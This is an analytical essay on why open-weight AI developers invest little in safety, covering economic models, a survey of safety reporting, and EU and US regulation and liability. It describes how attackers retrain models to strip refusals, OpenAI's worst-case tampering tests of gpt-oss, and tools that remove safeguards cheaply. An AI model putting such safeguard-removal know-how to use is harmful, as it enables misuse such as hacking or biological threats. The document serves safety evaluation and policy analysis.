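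The developer stops doing safety work beyond the baseline well before φ reaches zero. With ten agencies, it does no extra work unless φ is above 0.2. With a hundred agencies that still do some safety training of their own, the threshold is only 0.02. A developer whose model is very widely used can therefore justify some extra safety work even if it receives only a small share from each customer. The prediction is less stark for DeepSeek or Moonshot than for a small developer with no hosted service, because DeepSeek and Moonshot have some income from users and Moonshot's licence gives it a claim on large hosts.

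Tsoy's economic model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers frequent, lower-impact errors that decline predictably as a developer adds safety data, unlike the risk that an AI model helps someone make a pathogen. The firms in the analysis also want their products to be safe because they bear losses when something goes wrong, whereas someone who strips the refusals from a downloaded model pays no fee and bears little of the harm. A downstream firm such as the travel agency makes up for what the provider neglects when a chatbot makes errors, but no such firm has the same reason to prevent misuse, so the developer's underinvestment reduces safety directly.

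### Why a weak rule backfires in another model

An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), models the bargaining differently. An upstream and a downstream developer agree on how to split the revenue before either of them invests. In one illustration, the upstream developer brings a model to a performance of 21 and the downstream developer raises it to 25, which earns revenue of 25. With an 80% share, the upstream developer receives 20. The two can agree to share revenue even when one has much higher costs, because a downstream developer that dislikes the terms can walk away. In general, downstream developers improve the model, sell it unchanged or decline to use it.

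*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) applies this approach to safety. In its simplest case, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each developer's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. If two developers split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.5.

If a regulator requires the downstream developer to reach at least 0.49, the upstream developer can stop investing, because the other must then reach that level alone. The upstream developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the downstream developer's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005. Safety drops to 0.49, so a minimum set slightly below what the market already provided makes the product less safe. If the regulator instead requires at least 0.5 from the upstream developer and a final level of 1, safety is double its unregulated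 level and each developer's profit rises to 0.25. Each was willing to invest more if the other did too, and the rule ensures that both do.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, mainly because downstream firms react differently when the provider does less. In Tsoy's model, data costs the same per unit however much a firm buys, so each firm makes up the whole shortfall with or without a rule. A minimum below the firm's target therefore gives the provider no new opportunity. In the 2025 model, each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. If the upstream developer does less when there is no rule, the downstream developer still adds only a fixed amount. The remaining shortfall reduces the revenue that the upstream developer shares, a penalty that a weak rule removes.

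The timing of the bargain also matters, because an upstream developer with a share agreed in advance keeps that share even if it does nothing, whereas Tsoy's provider negotiates after investing and has less to sell if it has invested too little. Which model is more realistic depends on the kind of safety work. Collecting more examples of correct answers may cost about the same per example, but eliminating the last few failures is usually much harder than eliminating the first.

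A weak safety rule for downstream developers can lead the upstream developer to cut its own safety work, but only if the upstream developer receives part of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues found that the range of rules that backfire in this way is narrower when its share is small. A developer that receives nothing, as with a model that is free to download, does no safety work and so has none to cut. The danger of a weak downstream rule is therefore greater for hosted models and for open-weight developers that have begun to collect licence fees.

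### Reputation in place of fees

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, let the upstream developer choose how open to be, on a scale ω from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open). Its income is the total revenue multiplied by

εω + δ(1 − ω)

where δ is its agreed share of the revenue and ε is a gain in reputation. If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the developer of an almost closed model receives about half of the revenue, and opening the model completely replaces that with a reputational gain worth a tenth of it. The developer saves on hosting, because users run an open model themselves, and the downstream developer finds an open model cheaper to improve.

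The regulation they study concerns openness and not safety. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some of its documentation duties. In the model, a developer whose openness falls below a threshold θ pays a penalty p, which stands for the cost of those duties. It prefers to keep the model closed whenever

p < θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − h)·α1

where α0 and α1 are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning and h is the cost of hosting per unit of performance (written c_ω in the original). A larger share of revenue makes the developer harder to persuade, and a larger gain in reputation makes it easier.

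A penalty too small to change how open the upstream developer makes the model leaves both developers worse off. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the upstream developer may withdraw the model. For a weak model, a well-chosen rule can leave both better off, because the downstream developer improves an open model so much that there is more revenue to share. For a stronger model, the rule mostly moves income from the upstream developer to the downstream one.

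This economic model treats safety only as a cost, with the risks of an open release becoming more expensive to manage as the AI model becomes more open and more capable. The reputational gain ε is constant, so a developer gains as much goodwill from a dangerous open model as from a safe one. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety risks. If ε rose with safety, the reputational gain could cover the cost of safeguards that fees do not cover, but only to the extent that customers, investors or other developers can tell a safe release from an unsafe one.

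## Checking the prediction against what open-weight developers do

If developers base their choices on the returns just estimated, they should do less safety work on models they publish than on models they keep closed. The gap should be largest for misuse safeguards, which buyers seldom pay for, and smallest for reliability work, which helps sell hosted access. Developers should also be more willing to run filters on their own servers than to build lasting protection into weights that anyone can alter.

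The prediction is about how much effort developers put into safety, but the reports they publish with their models mostly describe methods and results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that these reports often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing the filtering took. Developers may also do careful safety work and never write about it. Published tests are therefore a rough substitute for figures on budgets and staff.

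### What developers report

The same paper includes the broadest survey of practice. It covers the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released a general-purpose language model in 2025. The researchers read the documentation for each organisation's most popular model and looked for five kinds of safeguard that suit open weights: filtering the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing tampered versions, releasing in stages, and tracing copies after release.

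Six of the ten developers described safety filtering. Five of those six wrote a paragraph or less, and some of those passages were about later safety training rather than filtering. Only OpenAI reported tests on tampered versions. None of the developers mentioned any of the other three safeguards. The table shows five of the ten models, plus Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was added from accounts of its launch.

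| Model | Safety filtering of training data | Tests on a tampered version | What the developer did with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | A paragraph | A separate paper | Went ahead with the release |
| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | One to three sentences | No mention | – |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | One to three sentences | No mention | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | No mention | No mention | – |
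| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai, 2025) | No mention | No mention | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, 2026) | Described, with its measured effect | Tested as released | Published the filtered version |

The survey cannot show that developers do less safety work on open models than on closed ones, because it covers only open models and the methods it covers are ones that closed developers have little need for. It also stops in October 2025. For newer models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, the best evidence comes from the outside testers mentioned above, who got few refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro and none from GLM-5.2 when they asked for help with hacking.

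Government testers in Britain and the United States found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The testers compared it with closed American models, on which they had to switch off the system-level safeguards that are active in the public versions.

Moonshot runs such a safeguard on its own service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 there with a filter active, and tested the official weights on another company's servers with no filter. The formula implies this division of effort. The audit can't show how much difference the filter made, because the model also reasoned before answering in the first setup but not the second.

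Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all published free, separate filter programs to go with their open models. This need not contradict the prediction, because a business that puts a chatbot in front of customers wants a filter, and may pay to run it on Alibaba's cloud or NVIDIA's chips.

Developers of image and video models report even less. The survey covered six such models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, and only two of the reports mention filtering for safety. The evidence of actual harm is also strongest for altered image models, so the developers with the clearest misuse problem have published the least about preventing it, which fits the prediction.

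In its launch post for Ergo, Amazon (2026) says it released the weights because customers want control over their AI, and it leads with scores for coding and office work, speed, and cost per task. The post is advertising, so it is good evidence of what Amazon thinks buyers value but poor evidence of what misuse tests the company ran.

Safety practices differ between companies more than any one account of incentives would suggest. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues reported that Meta had published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. Mistral, a French developer, had published a framework for moderating inputs but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities. Özcan and colleagues concluded that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to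 release.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong model, since a determined attacker will retrain it. They therefore retrained gpt-oss as an attacker would and measured how dangerous it became.

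OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is not a figure for what OpenAI spent. The researchers used the company's own best training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

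The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether publishing it would add to what was already available.

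The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On these, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Most of the gain from retraining came from the browser and from removing refusals. On one set of questions about biological threats, the version OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer.

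The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Both the original and the retrained versions scored below o3, and none could break into any of the simulated networks unaided. The original had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released the model in August.

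The researchers also checked one of their own safeguards. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. This is only weak evidence against filtering in general, because halving a dataset is much less strict than the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

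### How far the gpt-oss result can be trusted

OpenAI let outsiders review the method before publication, though they could not block the release. SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models, made 22 recommendations, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. It rejected a proposal to use the model's best result from several attempts in every test, because it expected little gain. It also kept a laboratory troubleshooting test in its risk thresholds, which reviewers wanted removed, and did not run a proposed comparison of refusals in open and closed models.

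Some of the study's limitations make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. OpenAI gave the extra training only to its own model, and the rival open models would also have scored higher if someone had retrained them. Other limitations make gpt-oss look less dangerous. The training sets were small, the hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and nobody tried putting the filtered documents back. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

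The standard of comparison also changed during the testing, which is a more awkward problem. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, it found that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A developer that waits for its rivals to release models will therefore find this test easier to pass. Small gains can also add up to a large one, since ten successive releases that each add three points to the best open score add thirty in total. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

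The study also assumed that the refusals would fail and examined what would happen next, rather than trying to make a safeguard last. OpenAI warns that businesses may have to add their own safeguards to match the protection built into its hosted products. Leaving that work to businesses fits the prediction. But OpenAI cut the biology data for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini, so in that respect it did more for the open model than for the closed one.

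### Moonshot's reduction in hacking ability

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case for the prediction, because the company changed the model itself to reduce misuse. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed during training that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

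It then compared the published model with a version trained without the removal. Each model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts per task. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published one 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but that makes little difference to an attacker who tries several flaws. The published model is still better at writing such attacks than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

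Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Its limit on cyber capability therefore depends on what closed developers have already released, and will rise as they release more. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as organisations checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

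The same launch included a large gain in reliability. On a deliberately difficult internal test, 8.3% of the model's claims were wrong, down from 23.4% for Kimi K3. A company with a hosted service should want to do this kind of work. We can't tell from the two results how much Moonshot spent on each, since errors may have been easier to reduce than hacking ability.

OpenAI makes its money from closed models, and a disaster involving gpt-oss could damage that business. Moonshot also has business to lose, since it sells hosted access and is seeking licence fees from large cloud companies. Their behaviour is therefore consistent with the economic argument if they value their reputations enough, but neither company gives this as its reason. OpenAI says it is concerned that it cannot add protections to a published model or revoke anyone's access to it.

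### Other reasons for doing little

The simplest explanation other than weak incentives is a small budget. That may explain why a small developer does not build an elaborate safety programme, but not why so few large developers report a basic test. Z.ai and MiniMax lose far more than they earn, and safety testing competes with everything else for computing power. But Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Alibaba are among the richest companies in the world, and none of them reported tests on tampered versions of the models in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering can be cheap, and Moonshot managed to train and test a second version of its model for comparison.

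Weak domestic rules better explain the low general level of safety work. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed the rules in July 2025, the United States had no enforceable framework for open-weight models. China's 2023 measures covered both open and closed models but dealt much more with content, intellectual property and users' rights than with dangerous capabilities. Rules cannot explain the differences within a country, though. OpenAI, Google and Meta faced the same federal rules but behaved differently. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

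The Chinese government has since become more concerned about hacking. A week before Moonshot announced its changes, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that find software flaws. The proposal probably did not cause the changes, because Moonshot had removed data at two stages of training, which must have taken longer than a week. But the company may have seen the rules coming, in which case its restraint is partly a response to regulation.

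Developers may also have believed that their models were not dangerous enough to need more work. This was reasonable in 2025, and OpenAI's tests supported it, but it is less reasonable now. Import AI (2026) reports that on the UK AI Security Institute's 70 tests of specific hacking skills, GLM-5.2's results were closest to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released only 4.3 months earlier. Large gaps remain on the hardest tasks. In the government tests, Kimi K3 failed all 41 attempts to take control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20 successes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the institute considers such gaps no reason for complacency.

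If this explanation is right and developers did little because the danger was small, they should do more as their models improve, even if their income from safety stays the same. Moonshot's decision to trim K3.1 Pro after seeing its hacking ability rise fits this prediction. But one company doesn't establish a trend, and Moonshot could have made the same decision to protect its reputation as public alarm about AI-assisted hacking grew.

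Finally, developers may think that safeguards on open weights are futile. The evidence on durability supports this belief for refusals and tamper-resistant training, and the belief would explain why no developer in the survey reported any tamper-resistant training. But a developer that expects users to strip out the refusals has all the more reason to find out what the model can do without them, so this belief would not explain the lack of tests on tampered versions. Nor would it explain why no developer in the survey reported a staged release, which needs no durable safeguard because the developer can watch how people use the hosted model before publishing the weights.

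Lack of incentive is still the explanation that fits the most cases, but this is partly because it is so flexible. It can account for a developer that does nothing about safety and, if we assume reputation matters enough, for one that does a lot. We can't distinguish it from the alternatives using reports published after the fact.

### What a test as strong as the drug study would need

Budish and colleagues could rely on FDA records and on accidental differences in patent life. AI developers mostly choose what to report, and they choose which models' weights to release. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss after judging it to be below "High" risk. A more dangerous model would need more safeguards and be more likely to stay closed, so open models would show less safety work in a simple comparison even if openness had no effect on incentives.

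A better test would follow companies that publish some models and keep others closed, and record the share of computing and staff time that goes to safety on each. When a company opens a line of models that it used to keep closed, the estimated effect is

(open line after − open line before) − (closed line after − closed line before)

Suppose the share of computing used for safety falls from 4% to 3% on the line the company opens and rises from 4% to 5% on the line that stays closed. The estimated effect of openness is a fall of two percentage points. Subtracting the change in the closed line removes the effects of anything company-wide, such as a new law, a better testing method or a budget cut.

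Ideally, the change in openness should come from outside the company. A court ruling on whether copyright covers model weights would do this, and it would change every developer's ability to charge hosts at about the same time. Moonshot's stricter licence for Kimi K3 is a less reliable test because the company wrote it, but it should still have raised the return on reliability work by giving Moonshot a claim on other hosts' income. If income drives safety work, Moonshot's reliability work should have grown faster than its work on preventing misuse after the licence changed.

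Filters on a developer's own servers could serve the same purpose as fixed-dose combinations did in the drug study, because the company keeps exclusivity over them. If giving up exclusivity discourages safety work, a company that opens its models would cut back on safeguards in the weights but keep investing in its filters. If the cause is instead a small budget or lax regulation, it would neglect both.

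Even with full access to company records, the sample would be small. The drug study covered 990 drugs approved over thirty years, while the survey of open-weight practice identified its ten leading developers from a single year's releases. Even fewer developers publish some models while keeping others closed. A study of that size could detect a collapse in safety work like the one in new uses for drugs, but probably not a modest decline. Outside testers could add a measure that does not depend on what developers disclose by attacking every new model, open or closed, with the same methods and budget in the week it comes out.

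## Deciding who should bear the cost: regulation and liability

A legal duty can make companies do safety work that buyers would never fund. Drug companies pay for the trials behind a new drug's first use because the FDA won't let them sell the drug otherwise, so all their income from the drug depends on those trials. Under a similar duty, an AI developer would have to consider whether the model as a whole would still be profitable with the required safeguard. A developer that gives its weights away may find that it wouldn't be, and may then keep the weights private.

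Liability makes someone pay after harm has happened. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation works better when those who cause harm could not pay for all of it or would probably escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when they know more about the risks than a regulator does. Misuse of open-weight models has both problems that favour regulation, since a fraudster is hard to find and may have no money. But developers know more than regulators about which safeguards work, which favours liability.

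### Who answers for a copied drug

The maker of a generic has to prove that its copy is equivalent to the original, so the copy should never be worse. Regulators also control later changes to approved drugs. Williams and colleagues write that in the EU and Britain, a company can make minor changes by notifying the regulator but needs approval in advance for major ones.

American law shields makers of generic drugs from most lawsuits over their warnings. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for years. They argued that state law required a stronger warning. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4 because federal law requires a generic to carry the same label as the brand-name drug, so its maker could not have changed the warning alone.

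*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended generic drug makers' protection from liability to claims that a drug's design is unsafe. A jury had awarded Karen Bartlett $21 million after a generic painkiller destroyed much of her skin. The appeals court had reasoned that the maker could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because almost any conflict between state and federal law would disappear if companies could comply by leaving the market.

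Patients can still sue a brand-name company over its label, because the company can strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA. But in most states, only patients who took the brand can sue. If generics have 80% of the market, the brand's maker can be held liable for only about 20% of the injuries, even though its label sets the warning for generics too. Generic makers have little reason to look for new side effects. Monitoring an old drug for side effects therefore has much the same problem as finding new uses for it.

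A few state courts have adopted innovator liability, which lets patients sue the original maker over a generic's label. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim over a generic that a pregnant woman took in 2007, although Novartis had sold its rights to the brand in 2001. Massachusetts allows such claims only if the original maker was reckless, and most American courts reject them. Innovator liability gives the company that writes the warning a reason to get it right for every patient. It also makes that company pay for injuries from generics that earned it nothing, and it can recover that cost only by charging more while it has exclusivity.

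### How far those rules fit modified models

*Mensing* protects generic drug makers from failure-to-warn claims because they cannot change the label. That reasoning does not support similar protection for downstream developers, who can change almost anything about a model, or for hosts, who can add a filter.

Innovator liability fits the upstream developer better, but still imperfectly. When a brand-name company strengthens its warning, generic makers have to follow. But an open-weight developer can't update copies people have already downloaded, so liability can only influence what the developer does before release. The developer also has no exclusive period in which to collect the cost of liability in advance.

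Holding the original developer responsible for a model whose refusals someone has removed would go further than innovator liability. The California patient took an accurate copy of the brand's drug, with the warning the brand had written. The altered model is more like tablets contaminated by a generic maker, for which nobody would blame the brand. The case against an AI developer would have to be that it knew how cheaply people could remove its safeguards and published the weights without finding out what the altered model could do.

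Williams and colleagues suggest an equivalence test that would require modified models to meet the same safety benchmarks as the originals. If models ever needed approval before release, major modifications might need new approval. The researchers offer this as an analogy and do not recommend it.

Such an equivalence test would cost almost nothing for a host that runs the original file, because comparing its copy with the developer's shows whether they are identical. The test could be demanding for businesses that fine-tune the model, but it would reveal accidental damage to the refusals. However, equivalence only keeps a modified model as safe as the original. If the original's refusals are easy to remove, those of an equivalent version probably are too.

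### Four places to put the duty

| Who bears the duty | What it could achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Safer training data and tests on altered versions | Control ends at release |
| Downstream developer | Retesting after each major change | Malicious modifiers hide |
| Hosting site | Removal of dangerous altered models | Copies move elsewhere |
| User | Deterrence and punishment | Many are untraceable or cannot pay |

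Upstream developers are few and usually have money, and only they can filter the original training data. Williams and colleagues list other duties a regulator could give them, such as vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning and cutting off anyone who breaks the rules. These duties depend on the developer hosting the model, and the researchers accept that many would be impractical for open models. An open-weight developer can still test how people might alter its model, leave a margin of safety for those alterations, and warn users which ones are dangerous.

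A duty to test altered versions looks like the best of these to start with. OpenAI has shown that such testing is feasible, and the survey of ten leading open-weight developers found no other company that reported doing it. Developers can use the test to learn how altered versions of a model behave before they publish it, although testing does not make a safeguard last.

If only upstream developers had duties, a regulator would have no direct power over a dangerous modification. A company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent to do. Duties on downstream developers would close that gap, but they would fall on thousands of businesses, many of which are small and lack the information about the original model needed to judge its risks. The bargaining model by Laufer and colleagues also suggests that a weak downstream rule can lead the upstream developer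 to do less on safety.

Hosting sites are an obvious place to control altered models, because Hugging Face hosts so many of them, often openly labelled as altered. Williams and colleagues leave these sites for later research. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to act when it learns of illegal material, but a model is not illegal just because its refusals have been removed. Lawmakers could outlaw the worst models. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, for example, includes an offence covering AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. Such an offence would give a site a clear reason to remove a model without judging whether it is dangerous in general.

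Criminal law already applies to users who commit crimes with a model, but it matters most when police can find them. Such users are hard to find, which is the main reason to consider the other three.

### Which modifiers to cover

Williams and colleagues propose introducing duties in stages. Governments would first publish voluntary guidance, and any rules for upstream developers would require them to consider how others might modify their models. Regulators would then watch for harm from modified models and regulate downstream developers only if these measures were not enough.

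Their proposed test would cover a modifier only if the law already regulates the original model. The modifier would then have duties if it intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way, or if it had some other reason to believe the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such a reason might be that the upstream developer warned against the change, the model became much more capable at dangerous tasks, or the change took a great deal of computing.

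A modifier covered by the test would have to register with the authorities, describe the change and explain its purpose. It would also have to show either that the change does not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that the modifier has dealt with the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment. Modifiers could be exempt if the upstream developer had shown that the model is harmless even without its safeguards.

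In the earlier examples, the test would cover someone who uses Heretic on a powerful model, however little computing it takes. It would not cover an insurer whose fine-tuning accidentally weakens the model's refusals, unless the insurer had reason to expect a serious risk. This distinction is sensible because the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger when the most worrying modification is also one of those that need the least. But it gives businesses a reason not to test their models, since those that never test won't learn that they have damaged the safeguards. A simple duty to retest after fine-tuning would remove ignorance as an excuse.

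### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The company must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

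Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, and their foreign developers need not appoint a European representative. The copyright and training-data duties still apply. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, which rules out the most capable open-weight models.

The exemption also depends on the model's licence. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny it to models whose licences restrict use above a certain scale or require separate commercial agreements. A smaller model under Apache 2.0 could qualify, but one under a licence like Kimi K3's probably could not. A developer that uses its licence to earn income from large hosts may therefore take on extra paperwork.

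A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that because developers can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. These are measures an open-weight developer can carry out.

The rules for people who modify models are much less well targeted. Under the guidelines, a modifier generally takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. If a processor does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $4 an hour, reaching the threshold would cost about $9 million, whereas removing a model's refusals costs less than $200. *The Open-Weight Paradox*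 calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications use far less computing than the threshold.

Product liability covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive treats software as a product, and anyone who substantially modifies a product as part of a business can be liable as its manufacturer. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which probably exempts most hobbyists who publish altered models. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so most fraud victims would get nothing from it.

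### What American states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It applies to open-weight models because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying. Developers of covered models must publish a basic report on each one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model.

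SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It sets no level of safety that a model must meet. A company could disclose that it never tests altered versions of its models and still comply. It also has some reason to promise little, since it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Still, the disclosures should help customers and investors tell careful developers from careless ones.

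The civil penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. Judging by their revenue for the first half of 2026, Z.ai and MiniMax may stay below it this year. Even if they trained a model above the computing threshold, they would only have to give California the basic report and notice of incidents, and the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

Much of the misuse associated with open-weight models also falls outside SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Ordinary fraud and abusive images fall far below these thresholds. Developers must also report an unauthorised modification of the weights that injures someone, but a licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises modification, so they would have to report the injury only if it met another of the law's definitions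 of a reportable incident.

People who remove safeguards are outside the law too, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 calculations, which would cost about $280 million on the same assumptions as before. Under an earlier California bill, SB 1047, fine-tuning would have created a new regulated model only above 3 × 10^25 calculations, according to the California State Assembly. Below that, the original developer's duty of care would have extended to altered versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes its successor as a transparency law.

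New York's RAISE Act follows the same design. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of California's definitions but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it applies from January 2027 to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the law exempts academic research and omits an earlier requirement for outside audits. BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

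Illinois restored the audits in SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind to require them. The bill's engrossed text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its fee cannot depend on the result. But it checks whether the company has met the disclosure requirements and followed its own framework, so an audit can confirm that a company followed its framework even if that framework is weak. Private individuals cannot sue under the act, though it leaves their other legal rights intact.

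All three laws reach foreign companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. But it is harder to collect a fine from a company with no American office or assets. The firm also says that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

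### The federal evaluation process

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary process for evaluating advanced models. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The order disclaimed any licensing, but the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after the company expanded access to them. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and restored Fable weeks later with tighter safeguards. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes most regulation, but the criticism that companies could not know the standard in advance is fair.

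The government had leverage in this episode largely because Anthropic hosted its models and could withdraw them. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order to stop would have changed little. For open-weight models, any such review has to happen before release, and a Chinese developer has no obligation to take part. American officials can still test its models after release, as they did with Kimi K3, but by then anyone can have a copy.

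| Rules | Open-weight developers | Foreign developers | People who remove safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with some exemptions below systemic risk | Yes, if they supply the EU market | Only with very large amounts of computing |
| California SB 53 | Yes, above 10^26 calculations | Yes | In practice, no |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes, above 10^26 calculations | Yes | In practice, no |
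| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, above 10^26 calculations | Yes | In practice, no |
| Federal evaluation process | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |

### Finding small modifiers

A law that covered everyone who removes safeguards would be hard to enforce, because many of them publish nothing. That is a strong reason not to rely on such a law, but it could still be worth having, because most of the danger comes from altered models that people share. A regulator could send notices about those models, as Meta did to the Heretic project, even when no developer had a financial reason to do so.

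Heretic responded by opening a mirror abroad, so enforcement would probably make altered models harder to find but not unavailable. That might stop a casual user but do little against a determined criminal. For the most dangerous capabilities, the law has to apply before the first release.

### When liability keeps the weights private

Liability can make a developer improve a model or stop publishing it, depending partly on how much of the model's benefit the developer receives. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model is worth $100 million to its users over two years, and that the developer receives 8% of this, or $8 million. Misuse would cause $60 million of harm. A safeguard costing $5 million would prevent 60% of that harm, leaving $24 million. The table gives all results in millions of dollars.

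| Rule | Developer's gain without the safeguard | Developer's gain with it | What the developer does | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 8 | 3 | Publishes without it | 40 |
| Pays 8% of the harm | 3.2 | 1.1 | Publishes without it | 40 |
| Pays 20% of the harm | −4 | −1.8 | Keeps the weights private | 0 |
| Must include the safeguard, no liability | Not allowed | 3 | Publishes with it | 71 |

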